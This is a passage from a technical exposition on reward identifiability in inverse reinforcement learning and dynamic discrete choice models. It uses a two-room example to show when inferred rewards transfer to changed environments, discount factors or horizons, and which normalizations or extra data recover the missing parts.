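r0 gives the correct answer in every row for a player who simply enjoys pressing "go right". In the original building, this player behaves exactly like one who enjoys the right room, so no other formula could do better using the same record. The record does not even limit the answer to a range. Start from the reward that pays 1 in the right room and add a state potential that is d units higher in the right room than in the left. The difference with swapped buttons becomes −9 − 18d, which can be any number at all.

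The formula includes only the states and actions that a policy reaches. For example, if a city changes the traffic lights in its northern districts, r0 still gives correct differences between routes that stay in the south.

Suppose that P* moves at most a share δ of the next-state probability for any state and action, and that V† varies by at most D between states. Then the error in a value difference is at most 2γδD/(1 − γ). For the swapped buttons, δ and D are both 1, and the error equals the bound of 18. If δ were 0.01, the bound would be 0.18. But D is not identified, so the analyst cannot confirm from the record that the error is small.

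### A new discount factor or a shorter horizon

Now keep the original transition law and change how much each step counts. Let w_t be the weight on step t, with w₀ = 1. The unknown soft value of the state at step t + 1 enters the total twice: with weight γw_t as the future value of the previous action, and with weight −w_{t+1} as the value of the current state. The pseudo-value minus the true value is therefore

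−V†(s₀) + Σ_t (γw_t − w_{t+1}) E[V†(s_{t+1})].

With the demonstrator's own weights, w_t = γ^t, every term in the sum is zero. With another discount factor γ*, the term for step t has the coefficient (γ − γ*)γ*^t. An evaluator who is less patient than the demonstrator (γ* < γ) will therefore overrate policies that move early into states the demonstrator valued highly. In the two rooms with γ* = 0.5, the error in the difference is 0.4 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.8, so the table shows 1.8 when the true difference is 1.

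*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that earlier results on identifying rewards from behaviour, including those of Cao and colleagues, assume exponential discounting, where w_{t+1} = γw_t at every step for a fixed γ. Hyperbolic weights such as w_t = 1/(1 + t) do not satisfy this condition, because the ratio between successive weights changes with t.

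A similar error arises when a rollout, meaning one simulated run of a policy, stops after T steps. All later weights are then zero, and the sum reduces to γ^T E[V†(s_T)]. The same term appears in a proof in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where it vanishes because the trajectory is infinite. In a finite rollout it can be large. With γ = 0.99 and T = 100, the weight γ^T is 0.37, so if two policies end in states whose soft values differ by 10 units, the comparison of their 100-step totals is wrong by 3.7 units. The weight does not fall below 0.01 until T = 459.

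In the two rooms, over ten steps with γ = 0.9, always going right earns 5.51 more than always going left under the true reward and 5.86 more under r0. The gap of 0.35 is 0.9^10. An analyst can recover the infinite-horizon difference of 9 from the short rollouts by adding to each policy's return γ^T times its pseudo-value from the state where the rollout stops. This does not recover the true ten-step difference, which depends on the unidentified V†.

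The error can be much worse if policies stop at different times. r0 is never positive, so extra steps can only lower the total, which makes stopping early look like an advantage. Suppose the evaluator stops counting when the player first enters the right room. Always going right reaches it after one press, and always going left never does. Neither policy earns any true reward while the evaluator is counting, so the true difference is 0. But the pseudo-values are −0.34 for going right and −12.41 for going left, a difference of 12.07. The gap equals the discounted soft value of the right room, 0.9 × 13.41.

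An ending causes no error if the demonstrator also had no choices or rewards after it, because the soft value there is zero. For example, a demonstrator who plans for a fixed number of steps may choose differently as the end approaches. If the analyst estimates a separate policy for each step and uses its log as that step's pseudo-reward, the soft values cancel between steps and the final one is zero, so value differences over the same horizon are exact.

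### When a change does no harm

Some changes leave every policy comparison intact. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) gives an exact condition for predicting how a decision-maker would respond to a change. The same condition determines when policy comparisons carry over.

List the rewards of action a in all states as a vector r_a, and let F_a be the matrix whose row s holds the next-state probabilities after taking a in state s. The log identity becomes

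r_a = log π0_a + (I − γF_a)V†,

where I is the identity matrix. Pick any action J as a reference. Its equation gives V† = (I − γF_J)^(−1)(r_J − log π0_J), and substituting this into the equation for a gives

r_a = A_a r_J + log π0_a − A_a log π0_J, with A_a = (I − γF_a)(I − γF_J)^(−1).

If the analyst knew the rewards of one action, J, in every state, they could recover the rewards of all the other actions from the choices. The matrix A_a converts rewards for J into equivalent rewards for a. Multiplying a vector of rewards by (I − γF_J)^(−1) gives the value of collecting them while always choosing J. Multiplying that value by (I − γF_a) gives the rewards for a that would make always choosing a worth the same. If the rewards for J rise by x, the rewards for a must rise by A_a x for behaviour to stay the same.

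When the transition law or the discount factor changes but rewards stay the same, the decision-maker's new behaviour is identified if and only if every A_a is the same before and after the change. In that case, two rewards that produced the same behaviour in the old environment also do so in the new one. They still differ by potential shaping there, possibly with a different potential, so r0 also gives correct value differences between policies.

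Two 2014 papers, one by Victor Aguirregabiria and Junichi Suzuki and the other by Andriy Norets and Xun Tang, had already shown that behaviour under a new transition law is generally not identified. Peter Arcidiacono and Robert Miller (2020) extended the result to choices among more than two actions and to environments that change over time. Kalouptsidi and colleagues build on this work with a condition that covers almost any change to the model.

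Few changes meet the condition. Changing the transitions of only one action always violates it, because (I − γF_a) then changes for that action alone. The condition holds trivially if actions never affect the next state, because A_a is then the identity matrix under any transition law.

A less trivial case is a change that shifts the next-state probabilities by the same amount for every action in every state. Suppose the buttons are unreliable, so that "go right" leads to the right room 80% of the time and "go left" leads there 20% of the time. A repair raises these figures to 90% and 30%. Each press now brings 0.1 more soft value, whichever button the player presses and wherever they are. The error is the same for every policy, so it cancels when two policies are compared. Always pressing "go right" beats always pressing "go left" by 5.4 units both before and after the repair.

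### Which interventions have predictable effects

Kalouptsidi and colleagues also apply their condition to changes in rewards and in the set of actions. They classify the exercises that economists carry out with estimated models:

| Change | Example | Is the new behaviour identified? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a known amount to rewards | A college tuition subsidy | Yes |
| Removing an action | Ending a welfare programme | Yes, if the other transitions stay the same |
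| Changing rewards by a percentage | A subsidy for a share of firms' entry costs | Generally not |
| Giving one group the rewards of another | Women born in 1955 with a later cohort's preferences | Only in special cases |
| Adding an action | Insurance for farmers in rural India | Only if it is a mixture of existing actions |
| Changing the transition law | Steadier demand for concrete | Generally not |
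| Changing the discount factor | Television buyers who ignore the future | Generally not |

The two-room player shows why adding a known amount to the reward differs from changing the reward by a percentage. If the player receives 1 extra unit of reward for each press of "go right", the soft Bellman equation predicts that the share of "go right" presses will rise from 71% to 87%, whether the player likes the right room, dislikes the left room or enjoys pressing the button.

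Suppose we double the player's existing reward for pressing "go right" in each room. If the right room gives a reward of 1, the share of the time that the player in the left room presses "go right" rises to 85%. If instead the left room gives a reward of −1, doubling lowers the reward for pressing "go right" there, and the share falls to 64%. The two rewards fit the record equally well, but the same intervention has opposite effects under them because the record does not identify the amount being doubled.

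The effect of a percentage change in rewards is identified only if the percentage is the same for every action in a given state. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that if the percentage also differs between all states, the effect is identified only when actions do not influence the next state. They find just three kinds of reward change whose effects are identified under every transition law: adding known amounts, multiplying all rewards by one number, and adding one common amount to all rewards.

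This result affects one of the field's founding applications, Rust's 1987 study of bus engines, in which he calculated how often a bus company would replace engines as replacement became more expensive. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the company's response is not identified if replacement cost may vary with mileage and the increase is a percentage of that cost. Rust could calculate the response because he assumed that replacement costs the same at every mileage and that operating costs are zero at zero mileage.

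Removing an action can also remove states. In many models of firms entering and leaving a market, the state includes the firm's last action, so a firm that can no longer take an action can no longer be in the state that follows it. The prediction then depends on how the probability of reaching the removed states is redistributed among the remaining ones. The prediction is still identified when, as is common, the state consists of the last action and outside conditions the firm cannot influence.

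Demonstrations normally don't provide enough information to evaluate a new action, unless it is a mixture of existing ones. If a new action tosses a fair coin to choose between "go left" and "go right", its expected reward and transition probabilities are the averages of those for the two existing actions, so adding a state potential changes its reward by exactly the amount needed to keep behaviour the same. The analyst must still assume how the player's utility shocks apply to the new action.

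The effect of giving one group the other group's rewards is identified if the exchange covers every action and the matrices A_a match across the groups, as they do when both face the same transition law. It is not identified if the exchange covers only some actions.

Many published studies nevertheless report the effects of a new transition law. Most of them restrict the form of the reward, and Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that the resulting predictions are usually identified if the restriction is correct.

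### Predicting behaviour without knowing who gains

An analyst may be able to predict exactly what people will do after a change without knowing whether the change helps them. After the repair that raised the chances of reaching the right room from 80% and 20% to 90% and 30%, a soft-optimal player presses each button as often as before. Every reward that fits the demonstrations implies this prediction. But the repair adds 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 units to the value of any policy that starts in the left room if the right room gives a reward of 1, and adds nothing if the player only enjoys pressing "go right".

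This is because the repair changes how much a state potential adds to a policy's value. Before the repair, a potential c adds c(s) to the value of every policy from state s. After the repair, the same modification to the reward adds some other amount, c*(s). Each amount cancels when we compare two policies in the same environment, but a comparison across environments retains the difference c*(s) − c(s).

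The same thing happens if we double all of the player's rewards and leave the dynamics unchanged. Every reward that fits the demonstrations predicts that the player will then press "go right" 86% of the time. But the value of always going right rises from 9 to 18 if the original reward is 1 in the right room, and falls from −1 to −2 if it is −1 in the left room.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that the change in welfare is identified if behaviour is identified and the intervention leaves the rewards and transitions of at least one action unchanged, because c* then equals c. The result also holds if the intervention adds known amounts to rewards, even for every action. They illustrate both kinds of failure with a model of firm entry and records of American land use, to which later sections return.

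### Rewards that depend on the next state

Skalse and his co-authors reach more pessimistic conclusions about transfer because they allow the reward to depend on the next state as well as the current state and action. This adds another source of ambiguity, because an analyst can move reward from one possible next state to another without affecting the demonstrator's behaviour, as long as the average over next states stays the same.

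*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* illustrates this with a grid world whose floor is slippery. A move to the right takes the agent straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right with equal probability, and the other moves slip in the same way. Suppose one reward gives 1 for landing anywhere to the right, and another gives −1 for landing straight right and 2 for landing on either diagonal. A move to the right averages 1 under both. If landings to the left get the same rewards with the opposite sign, moves up and down average 0. A demonstrator on the slippery floor therefore behaves identically under both rewards. On a dry floor, where every move goes straight, moving right gives 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

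*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* proves that, wherever the transition law changes, for any value one chooses, some reward that fits the old behaviour has that expected value in the new environment. Skalse and Abate add that the inferred reward can be as wrong as their measure allows, however small the change in the transition law.

These proofs do not apply directly to rewards of the form r(s,a). An appendix to the *Invariance* paper explains that such rewards don't depend on the next state, so reward cannot be moved between next states. But state potentials can still cause reversals after a small change in the dynamics. Suppose "go right" now leads to the left room 1% of the time and otherwise works. If the right room gives a reward of 1, always pressing "go right" beats always pressing "go left" by 8.91 units. Adding a potential of 100 in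 the right room and 0 in the left produces a new reward that fits the original record equally well, but makes always pressing "go right" 0.09 units worse than always pressing "go left".

This reward gives the player −90 for pressing "go right" in the left room and +101 for pressing "go left" in the right room. Few people would find it plausible, but the record alone does not rule it out. So for r(s,a) rewards, a small change in the environment puts the ranking in doubt only to the extent that very large potentials are credible.

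Skalse and Abate's negative result for a new discount factor uses only potential shaping, so it also holds for r(s,a) rewards. Shaping with a potential c leaves the term (γ* − γ) Σ γ*^t E[c(s_{t+1})] uncancelled, and this term differs between policies whenever they lead to different states. Scaling c up enough makes it outweigh the true difference, even if γ* is very close to γ. The only exception is an environment where actions never affect the next state.

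Skalse and Abate also show that the standard methods are not robust to any error in the transition law or discount factor assumed for the demonstrations. With r0, a mismeasured transition law is a milder problem than a real change in the environment. The analyst computes log π0 without using P, so errors in P affect only the calculated policy values. If the estimated law misplaces at most a share δ of the next-state probability, the error in a policy's pseudo-value is at most γδ/(1 − γ) times the spread of that pseudo-value across states. The analyst can estimate this spread from the record, unlike the spread of V†.

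### Training an agent on r0 in a new environment

An engineer might use r0 as the reward for training a new agent under P*. Van der Laan and colleagues show that their statistical framework covers how much pseudo-reward the agent will collect, because that amount depends only on r0 and on a transition law that the engineer knows. But estimating it precisely does not help determine how well the agent will do by the demonstrator's standards.

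A soft-optimal agent with a temperature of 1 and the same actions does not adapt to the new environment. Under r0, the soft value is zero in every state and the soft-optimal policy is π0 (Section 1). This holds for any transition law, so the agent behaves under P* exactly as the demonstrator did in the old environment.

In the building with swapped buttons, the agent therefore presses "go right" 71% of the time. Its pseudo-value from the left room is −6.01, the same as the demonstrator's in the original building, so comparing pseudo-values doesn't reveal a problem. But if the right room gives a reward of 1, the agent's true value from the left room is only 2.60. A soft-optimal agent trained on the true reward would press "go left" 71% of the time and get 6.40.

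An agent that exactly maximizes r0 does even worse. It always presses "go right", which gives it a pseudo-value of −3.41, and spends all its time in the left room, where it earns nothing.

### When the demonstrator's discount factor is unknown

The results so far assume that the analyst knows the demonstrator's discount factor γ, but γ cannot be identified from choices alone. With reward log π0, the soft value is zero for every γ, so a demonstrator with that reward would make the observed choices under any discount factor. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, attribute the general result to Rust (1994) and to Magnac and Thesmar.

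Analysts usually assume a discount factor. Hao and colleagues report that most applied studies fix it between 0.9 and 0.99, while studies that estimate it often find lower values. The choice can greatly affect the estimated difference in value between policies. For example, a player with γ = 0.9 who earns 1 per step in the right room presses "go right" 71% of the time, and so does a player with γ = 0.5 who earns 1.8. Under the player's own reward and discount factor, always going right beats always going left by 9 units in the first case and by 1.8 in the second. The pseudo-reward gives the correct difference in both cases if the analyst uses the player's discount factor.

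A wrong discount factor can also reverse a ranking. Suppose route A's pseudo-reward is 0.8 higher than route B's at the first turn and 1 lower at the second, one step later. The value of A minus the value of B is then 0.8 − γ, so A ranks higher for a driver with γ = 0.7 and B ranks higher for a driver with γ = 0.9.

Searching for a more plausible reward with the wrong γ does not help either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies several experts who share a reward but discount differently. It shows that if the analyst assumes the wrong discount factors, the true reward may not be among those that reproduce the experts' behaviour. In the two-room example, a reward of 1 per step in the right room fits the record if γ = 0.9 but not if γ = 0.5.

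Identifying γ requires extra knowledge about the reward. According to Hao and colleagues, a model with S states needs at least S + 1 further restrictions to identify both the rewards and the discount factor, with S for the state potential and one for γ. Suppose we know that the two-room player cares only about which room they are in and gains ρ per step from being in the right room. We can infer from the player's choices that γρ = 0.9. If we know that ρ is 1, γ is 0.9. If we know only that ρ is at most 1.2, γ is at least 0.75.

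Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord (2020) prove that if the reward is the same for two different state-action pairs, this can narrow the discount factor to a countable set of values. Abbring and colleagues later showed that this set has no more values than there are states.

Hao and colleagues use restrictions from economic theory, for example that profits do not fall when prices rise. Enough exact restrictions determine the whole reward for any assumed discount factor γ. Any further exact restriction becomes a polynomial equation in γ, of degree at most the number of states, and γ must be one of its roots between 0 and 1. Inequalities, such as the one about profits, rule out ranges of γ instead.

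Hao and colleagues apply the method to farmers' crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. In one group of fields, corn followed corn about 40% of the time. They assume only that a crop's payoff rises with its market profitability, and find that the discount factor for this group lies between 0.681 and 0.848, below the range most studies assume.

An interval like this is enough to rank two policies if their value difference under r0, which the analyst can compute for every γ, has the same sign throughout the interval. For the two routes above, the sign changes at γ = 0.8, inside the Iowa interval, so a driver whose discount factor is known only to lie in that interval might prefer either route.

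## Assumptions and data that recover the missing part

The demonstrations leave one number per state undetermined, and most comparisons in a changed environment depend on those numbers. An analyst who wants to compare routes after a bridge opens therefore needs something more, such as an assumption about the reward, a second set of demonstrations, or a measurement of what the demonstrator received.

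In the two-room building, every reward that fits the player's behaviour gives ρ for each step in the right room and 0.9(1 − ρ) for each press of "go right", up to an added constant, so ρ is the only other unknown. It is 1 for the player who likes only the right room and 0 for the player who likes only the button, and any other number fits the behaviour equally well. In the original building, always pressing "go right" beats always pressing "go left" by 9 units for every ρ. With the buttons swapped, the difference is 9 − 18ρ, so the analyst has to find out something about ρ to compare the two policies.

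The constant matters much less. Adding k to every reward adds k/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy that never stops, whatever the environment, so it cancels even when we compare one policy before the environment changes with another after it. We need the constant only to find the level or sign of a policy's value, to express a difference in value as a percentage, or to compare policies that stop at different times.

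### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists usually choose a *normalization*, an added restriction that selects one reward from those that fit. Van der Laan and colleagues write it in a general form. The analyst picks a reference policy ν and a function g of the state, and requires the average reward under ν to equal g in every state:

Σ_a ν(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s).

If g is zero and ν always takes the same action, this is the familiar restriction that one action has zero reward. If ν instead picks all actions equally often, the rewards in each state sum to zero.

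Every reward that fits has the form r0(s,a) + c(s) − γE[c(s')]. Averaging this over the actions of ν and setting the result equal to g gives

c(s) = g(s) − Σ_a ν(a|s) r0(s,a) + γE_ν[c(s')],

where E_ν averages over the next state when ν picks the action. Apart from the sign, this is the equation for the value of following ν when the reward is r0 − g. It has exactly one bounded solution, so exactly one reward meets the restriction. Let q be the Q-function of ν under the reward r0 − g, and let νq be its average over the actions of ν. Then c = g-adjusted value with the sign reversed, that is c = −νq, and substituting it gives

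r = g + q − νq.

An action's reward is thus the required average for the state plus the action's advantage under the reference policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* turns the formula into a procedure:

1. Estimate r0 with a classifier, as in Section 1.
2. Start with q = 0. For each recorded move from s to s' by action a, compute r0(s,a) − g(s) + γ Σ_a' ν(a'|s') q(s',a').
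3. Fit a regression that predicts these numbers from s and a, and make it the new q. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until q settles.
4. Subtract νq from q and add g.

If the regressions are exact, each round multiplies the error from starting at zero by γ. For γ = 0.9, less than 1% of that error remains after 44 rounds. An analyst who changes ν or g can keep the classifier and repeat only the later steps.

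Suppose the analyst sets the reward for "go left" to zero in both rooms. Always going left collects −1.241 per step under r0, so q is −12.41 for "go left" and −0.341 − 0.9 × 12.41 = −11.51 for "go right". Subtracting −12.41 from each gives a reward of 0 for "go left" and 0.9 for "go right", so the analyst has selected ρ = 0.

This reward still gives the correct difference of 9 in the original building. With the buttons swapped it also gives 9, although the true difference is −9 for a player who likes the right room. The error comes from the normalization, not the formula. The normalization is false for that player because pressing "go left" in the right room has a reward of 1. With g = 0 in the left room and g = 1 in the right room, the same procedure returns ρ = 1.

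If g is wrong, the recovered reward differs from the true one by potential shaping. The potential is the value of following ν when the reward is the error in g. Here g is 1 too low in the right room. A player who starts there and always goes left incurs that error once, so the potential is −1 in the right room and 0 in the left. If g were wrong by the same amount in every state, the potential would be constant and would not affect comparisons between policies.

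Normalizing also adds sources of estimation error. Unlike r0, the normalized reward depends on the transition law P and the discount factor γ, so mistakes in either affect it. The procedure also relies on data about the actions that ν takes. The error bound in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* contains the square root of the largest ratio of ν's action probability to π0's. If the demonstrator takes the reference action 1% of the time, this factor is 10. Part of the error from estimating π0 grows with the full ratio, which is 100.

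### What a zero payoff assumes

Economists often defend the assumption that one option has zero payoff as a statement of fact. Van der Laan and colleagues consider it reasonable to assign an immediate reward of zero to an outside option, such as not buying or not entering a market. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* describes such restrictions as often substantively meaningful.

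The case is strongest when taking the option ends the problem. Suppose a taxi driver can quit at any junction, and quitting has a total value of zero everywhere. The log identity then gives the driver's soft value in each state from the quitting rate there: V†(s) = −log π0(quit|s). A driver who quits 1% of the time in one state and 5% of the time in another has soft values of 4.6 and 3.0 in those states.

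The formula is correct only if quitting is worth zero in every state. If a driver who quits at the airport has to pay 2 units for the ride home, the true soft value there is 2 lower than the formula gives. A firm that leaves a market may sell its equipment or owe severance pay, so leaving may not be worth the same as never having entered.

Critics reply that such a zero becomes a substantive assumption once the dynamics change. The condition of Kalouptsidi and colleagues from Section 3 supports them, because few changes in the transition law meet it. When a change fails the condition, the normalization determines the prediction, as it did with the swapped buttons, and no amount of data from the original building would show that the normalization was wrong.

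*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL and Dynamic Discrete Choice Model* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2025), which relies on normalization, states that economists' methods aim to recover an exact reward for simulating interventions, and that this requires a "strong anchor action assumption".

Both sides can accept the same theorems but disagree about how often anyone knows an action's payoff in every state. The critics have the stronger argument when an analyst sets that payoff to zero only for convenience, because a convention gives no information about preferences. But the analyst can first check whether the question meets the condition of Kalouptsidi and colleagues, and needs to defend the zero only if it does not. Occasionally, the analyst can test the restriction with outside evidence such as land prices, as a later section describes.

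### Rewards that depend only on the state

Suppose instead that the demonstrator cares about where they are and not about which action they take. The reward then cancels when we compare two actions in the same state, leaving

log π0(a|s) − log π0(b|s) = γ( E[V†(s') | s,a] − E[V†(s') | s,b] ).

The left-hand side is observable, so these are linear equations in the unknown soft values. In the two rooms, the player's log-odds of pressing "go right" (the log of the ratio of its probability to that of "go left") are 0.9. The right-hand side is 0.9 times the gap in soft value between the rooms, so the gap is 1. The log identity then gives a reward 1 higher in the right room, so ρ = 1. With the buttons swapped, the analyst correctly predicts a difference of −9.

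Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward fits the behaviour if and only if these equations have a solution. There are usually more equations than unknowns, so the recorded behaviour can be inconsistent with a state-only reward. For example, if the player pressed "go right" 71% of the time in the left room and 60% of the time in the right room, the first figure would imply a gap of 1 and the second a gap of 0.45, so no state-only reward would fit. In such cases, a least-squares solution gives a reward that, in a certain sense, depends on the action as little as possible.

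But passing the test does not prove the assumption. The player who enjoys pressing "go right" also has log-odds of 0.9 in both rooms and passes. The analyst would conclude that this player loves the right room and predict −9 for the swapped building, when the true value is 9. The zero for "go left" caused the reverse error.

The assumption identifies the reward up to a constant only if the actions also have sufficiently varied effects. Specifically, any function of the state whose expected next value is the same for all actions in every state must be constant. If both buttons did the same thing, the player's choices would contain no information about the rooms.

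In their 2018 paper on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine proposed the condition that all states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Cao and colleagues point out that on some readings this condition is not enough, because every state may be linked even in an environment with a single action, where there are no choices to learn from.

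Their corrected version also requires that either every action leads to a single next state with certainty, or each state has as many actions with linearly independent next-state probabilities as it has possible next states. Under this requirement, the reward is identified up to a constant exactly when all states are linked. The two-room building qualifies because both rooms are reachable from either room.

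Linking can fail when, for example, a driver always alternates between day and night shifts. Day states lead only to night states and night states only to day states, so no state leads to both. Suppose the reward rises by 9 in every day state and falls by 10 in every night state. With γ = 0.9, the value of a pair of shifts that begins by day changes by 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, and the driver's choices stay the same. Even if the driver cares only about the state, we cannot tell from the record whether they prefer days or nights.

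### A second set of demonstrations

A second record from a different environment can replace an assumption about the form of the reward. Suppose two demonstrators share the reward r but face transition laws P₁ and P₂ and have discount factors γ₁ and γ₂. With V₁ and V₂ for their soft values, the log identity gives two expressions for the same reward:

r = log π₁ + V₁ − γ₁P₁V₁ = log π₂ + V₂ − γ₂P₂V₂.

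Setting the two expressions for the reward equal gives one equation for each state and action, with 2S unknown soft values. Cao and colleagues proved that the reward is identified up to a constant if the solutions to these equations differ only by constants added to the soft values. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned this condition into a computable test in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The test uses a matrix made by stacking the blocks [I − γ₁F¹_a, I − γ₂F²_a] for all actions a, where F¹_a and F²_a hold the next-state probabilities in the two environments. The reward is identified up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2S − 1.

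Suppose a second player with the same tastes plays in the building with swapped buttons. If β is the reward from pressing "go right", the log-odds of pressing it are β + 0.9ρ in the original building and β − 0.9ρ in the swapped one. The first record gives β + 0.9ρ = 0.9. If the second player presses "go right" 29% of the time, then β − 0.9ρ = −0.9, so ρ = 1 and β = 0. At 71%, ρ = 0 and β = 0.9, and at 50%, ρ = 0.5 and β = 0.45. The matrix has rank 3, as the theorem requires for two states, so only a constant remains undetermined.

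Alternatively, the second demonstrator can be in the same building but less patient. With γ = 0.5, the log-odds are β + 0.5ρ, so a player who likes the right room presses "go right" 62% of the time, and one who likes the button still presses it 71% of the time. Rolland and colleagues show that two discount factors in one environment identify a reward that may depend on the action if and only if the actions are varied enough to identify a state-only reward from one demonstrator.

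The method requires the demonstrators to share a temperature as well as a reward. A button-lover with γ = 0.5 and a temperature of 1.8 has log-odds of 0.9/1.8 = 0.5, the same as a room-lover with a temperature of 1. An analyst who wrongly assumes equal temperatures will mistake one for the other. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching a single demonstrator while the environment changes, which makes it more plausible that tastes stay the same, provided the demonstrator adapts to each change.

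Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators is enough to recover the missing part of the reward when the environment has a state variable that evolves on its own, such as the weather. A driver may enjoy sunny days but can't affect the weather, so adding a bonus for sunshine to the reward leaves the driver's behaviour the same in any climate.

The bonus also adds the same amount to every policy in a given environment, so policies there can be compared without knowing it. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward that fits the records from two environments gives the correct soft-optimal policy in a third exactly when a demonstrator in the third would reveal nothing further about the reward. They also show that records at two discount factors in the same environment suffice for any third discount factor if the transition matrix of some action commutes with those of all the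 other actions.

### Why similar environments help little

The rank test has only two outcomes, but the amount of information a second record adds can vary widely. Suppose "go right" fails 1% of the time in the second building, leading to the left room instead. The log-odds there are β + 0.891ρ. The rank is still 3, but the log-odds in the two buildings differ by only 0.009ρ. If ρ = 1, the player presses "go right" 71.1% of the time in one building and 70.9% in the other.

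The table compares three possible second records. For each, it gives the number of presses needed in each of the two records to estimate ρ with a standard error of 0.1 when the true ρ is 1. It also gives the angle between the reward changes that leave behaviour unchanged in the first record and those that leave it unchanged in the second, ignoring constants.

| Second record | Log-odds of "go right" | Angle | Presses needed in each record |
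|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons swapped | β − 0.9ρ | 84° | About 300 |
| Same building, γ = 0.5 | β + 0.5ρ | 15° | About 5,700 |
| "Go right" fails 1% of the time | β + 0.891ρ | 0.3° | About 12 million |

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) uses angles of this kind to bound how much is lost when an inferred reward is transferred to a new environment. For each transition law, the undetectable changes to the reward form a linear subspace with one dimension per state. Any two of these subspaces share the constants, so the first angle between them is zero. The second angle, θ, measures how close they are to sharing another direction. If both demonstrators come within ε of the best soft value under the inferred reward, a policy trained on that reward in any environment falls short by at most a constant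 times ε/sin²(θ/2). When θ is small, halving it makes the bound about four times larger.

The paper's example has two states, and actions have almost no influence on the next state. Although the rank condition holds, a reward with the opposite sign to the true one fits both demonstrators almost perfectly. A policy trained on that reward performs poorly in a third environment, where actions do affect the next state.

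The theorem is more useful for choosing environments than for calculating error bars, because its constant can be very large. For soft-optimal demonstrators with γ = 0.9, a temperature of 1 and rewards no larger than 1, one factor in the constant is e²⁰, or about 485 million. The constant is for the worst case, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open how much it can be improved.

They also prove that, with a single demonstrator and bounded possible rewards, an inferred reward transfers approximately to transition laws close enough to the original one. The bound rules out the very large potentials that, in Section 3, could reverse a ranking after a 1% fault.

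### Choosing the next environment

An engineer who can change a robot's surroundings can choose where to collect the next demonstration. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for choosing from a fixed list of environments. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the demonstrator is soft-optimal with a known temperature.

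The method starts with a warm-up in which the engineer takes each environment in turn, because early estimates of the reward are too poor to guide the choice. After that, each round has the same steps:

1. Estimate the reward from all demonstrations so far.
2. For each environment on the list, calculate how strongly soft-optimal behaviour there would respond to a small change in each direction of the reward.
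3. Compare this with the information that earlier demonstrations already provide about the same direction.
4. Collect the next demonstration where the ratio of new to existing information is largest.

In the two-room example, a long record from the original building determines β + 0.9ρ very precisely, but not how it divides between the room and the button. The swapped building is 200 times as sensitive to that division as the building with the 1% fault. Information grows with the square of sensitivity, so one press in the swapped building gives about as much information about the division as 40,000 presses in the faulty one. An engineer following the rule would therefore collect data in the swapped building.

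The same ratio limits how badly the current reward can perform in an environment, so the rule picks the environment where transfer might fail most. Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, the worst shortfall across the list of environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on the number of identifiable dimensions of the reward, and the length of the list affects only the warm-up. Their guarantee for cycling through the environments gets worse as the list grows, because many of those demonstrations may be redundant.

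For an environment not on the list, the bound has a second term, which covers directions of the reward that no listed environment provides information about. Further demonstrations do not reduce this term. If the buttons worked normally in every listed building, no selection rule could reveal ρ.

The engineer has to guess how long the warm-up should be, because the required length depends on the unknown reward. The method also needs a new soft-optimal policy for every environment whenever the reward estimate changes. Villin and colleagues have tested it only in small simulated environments.

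### Measuring what the demonstrator receives

Sometimes another source records outcomes but not actions. A hospital might have one data set of doctors' decisions and another of how patients in each condition fared under the same standard of care. If the recorded outcome y has an expected value of r(s,a), its average in each state is

g(s) = E[y|s] = Σ_a π0(a|s) r(s,a).

This is a normalization with the behaviour policy as the reference policy, and the data supply g. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that the two data sets together identify the reward, though neither does alone. Choosing ν = π0 also keeps the ratio of action probabilities at 1, so the penalty for a rare reference action disappears.

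Suppose a meter in each room records the player's average payoff. If it shows 0 in the left room and 1 in the right room, the formula r = g + q − νq gives 0 for both buttons in the left room and 1 for both in the right, so ρ = 1. If it shows 0.64 in both rooms, the formula gives 0.9 for "go right" and 0 for "go left", because 0.711 × 0.9 = 0.64. The constant is also known in both cases, so levels and the values of different starting states are identified.

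The outcome has to measure everything the demonstrator cares about. Data on patients' survival would omit a doctor's concern for cost or discomfort, and the analyst would then attribute that concern to the wrong states or actions. The analyst also needs outcomes for every state, including rare ones.

Assuming the wrong dollar value for a unit of choice noise can also cause errors. Suppose the meter shows $10 more per step in the right room, so ρ = $10. If a unit of choice noise is worth $10 to the player, the analyst should conclude that the player has no preference between the buttons. An analyst who assumes that a unit is worth $5 would infer from the choices that β + 0.9ρ = $4.50. That gives β = −$4.50, so this analyst would conclude that the player dislikes pressing "go right" by $4.50. Both conclusions fit the choices and the meter readings, so average outcomes by state do not identify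 the temperature, which sets the value of a unit of choice noise.

### Endings, rare changes and few features

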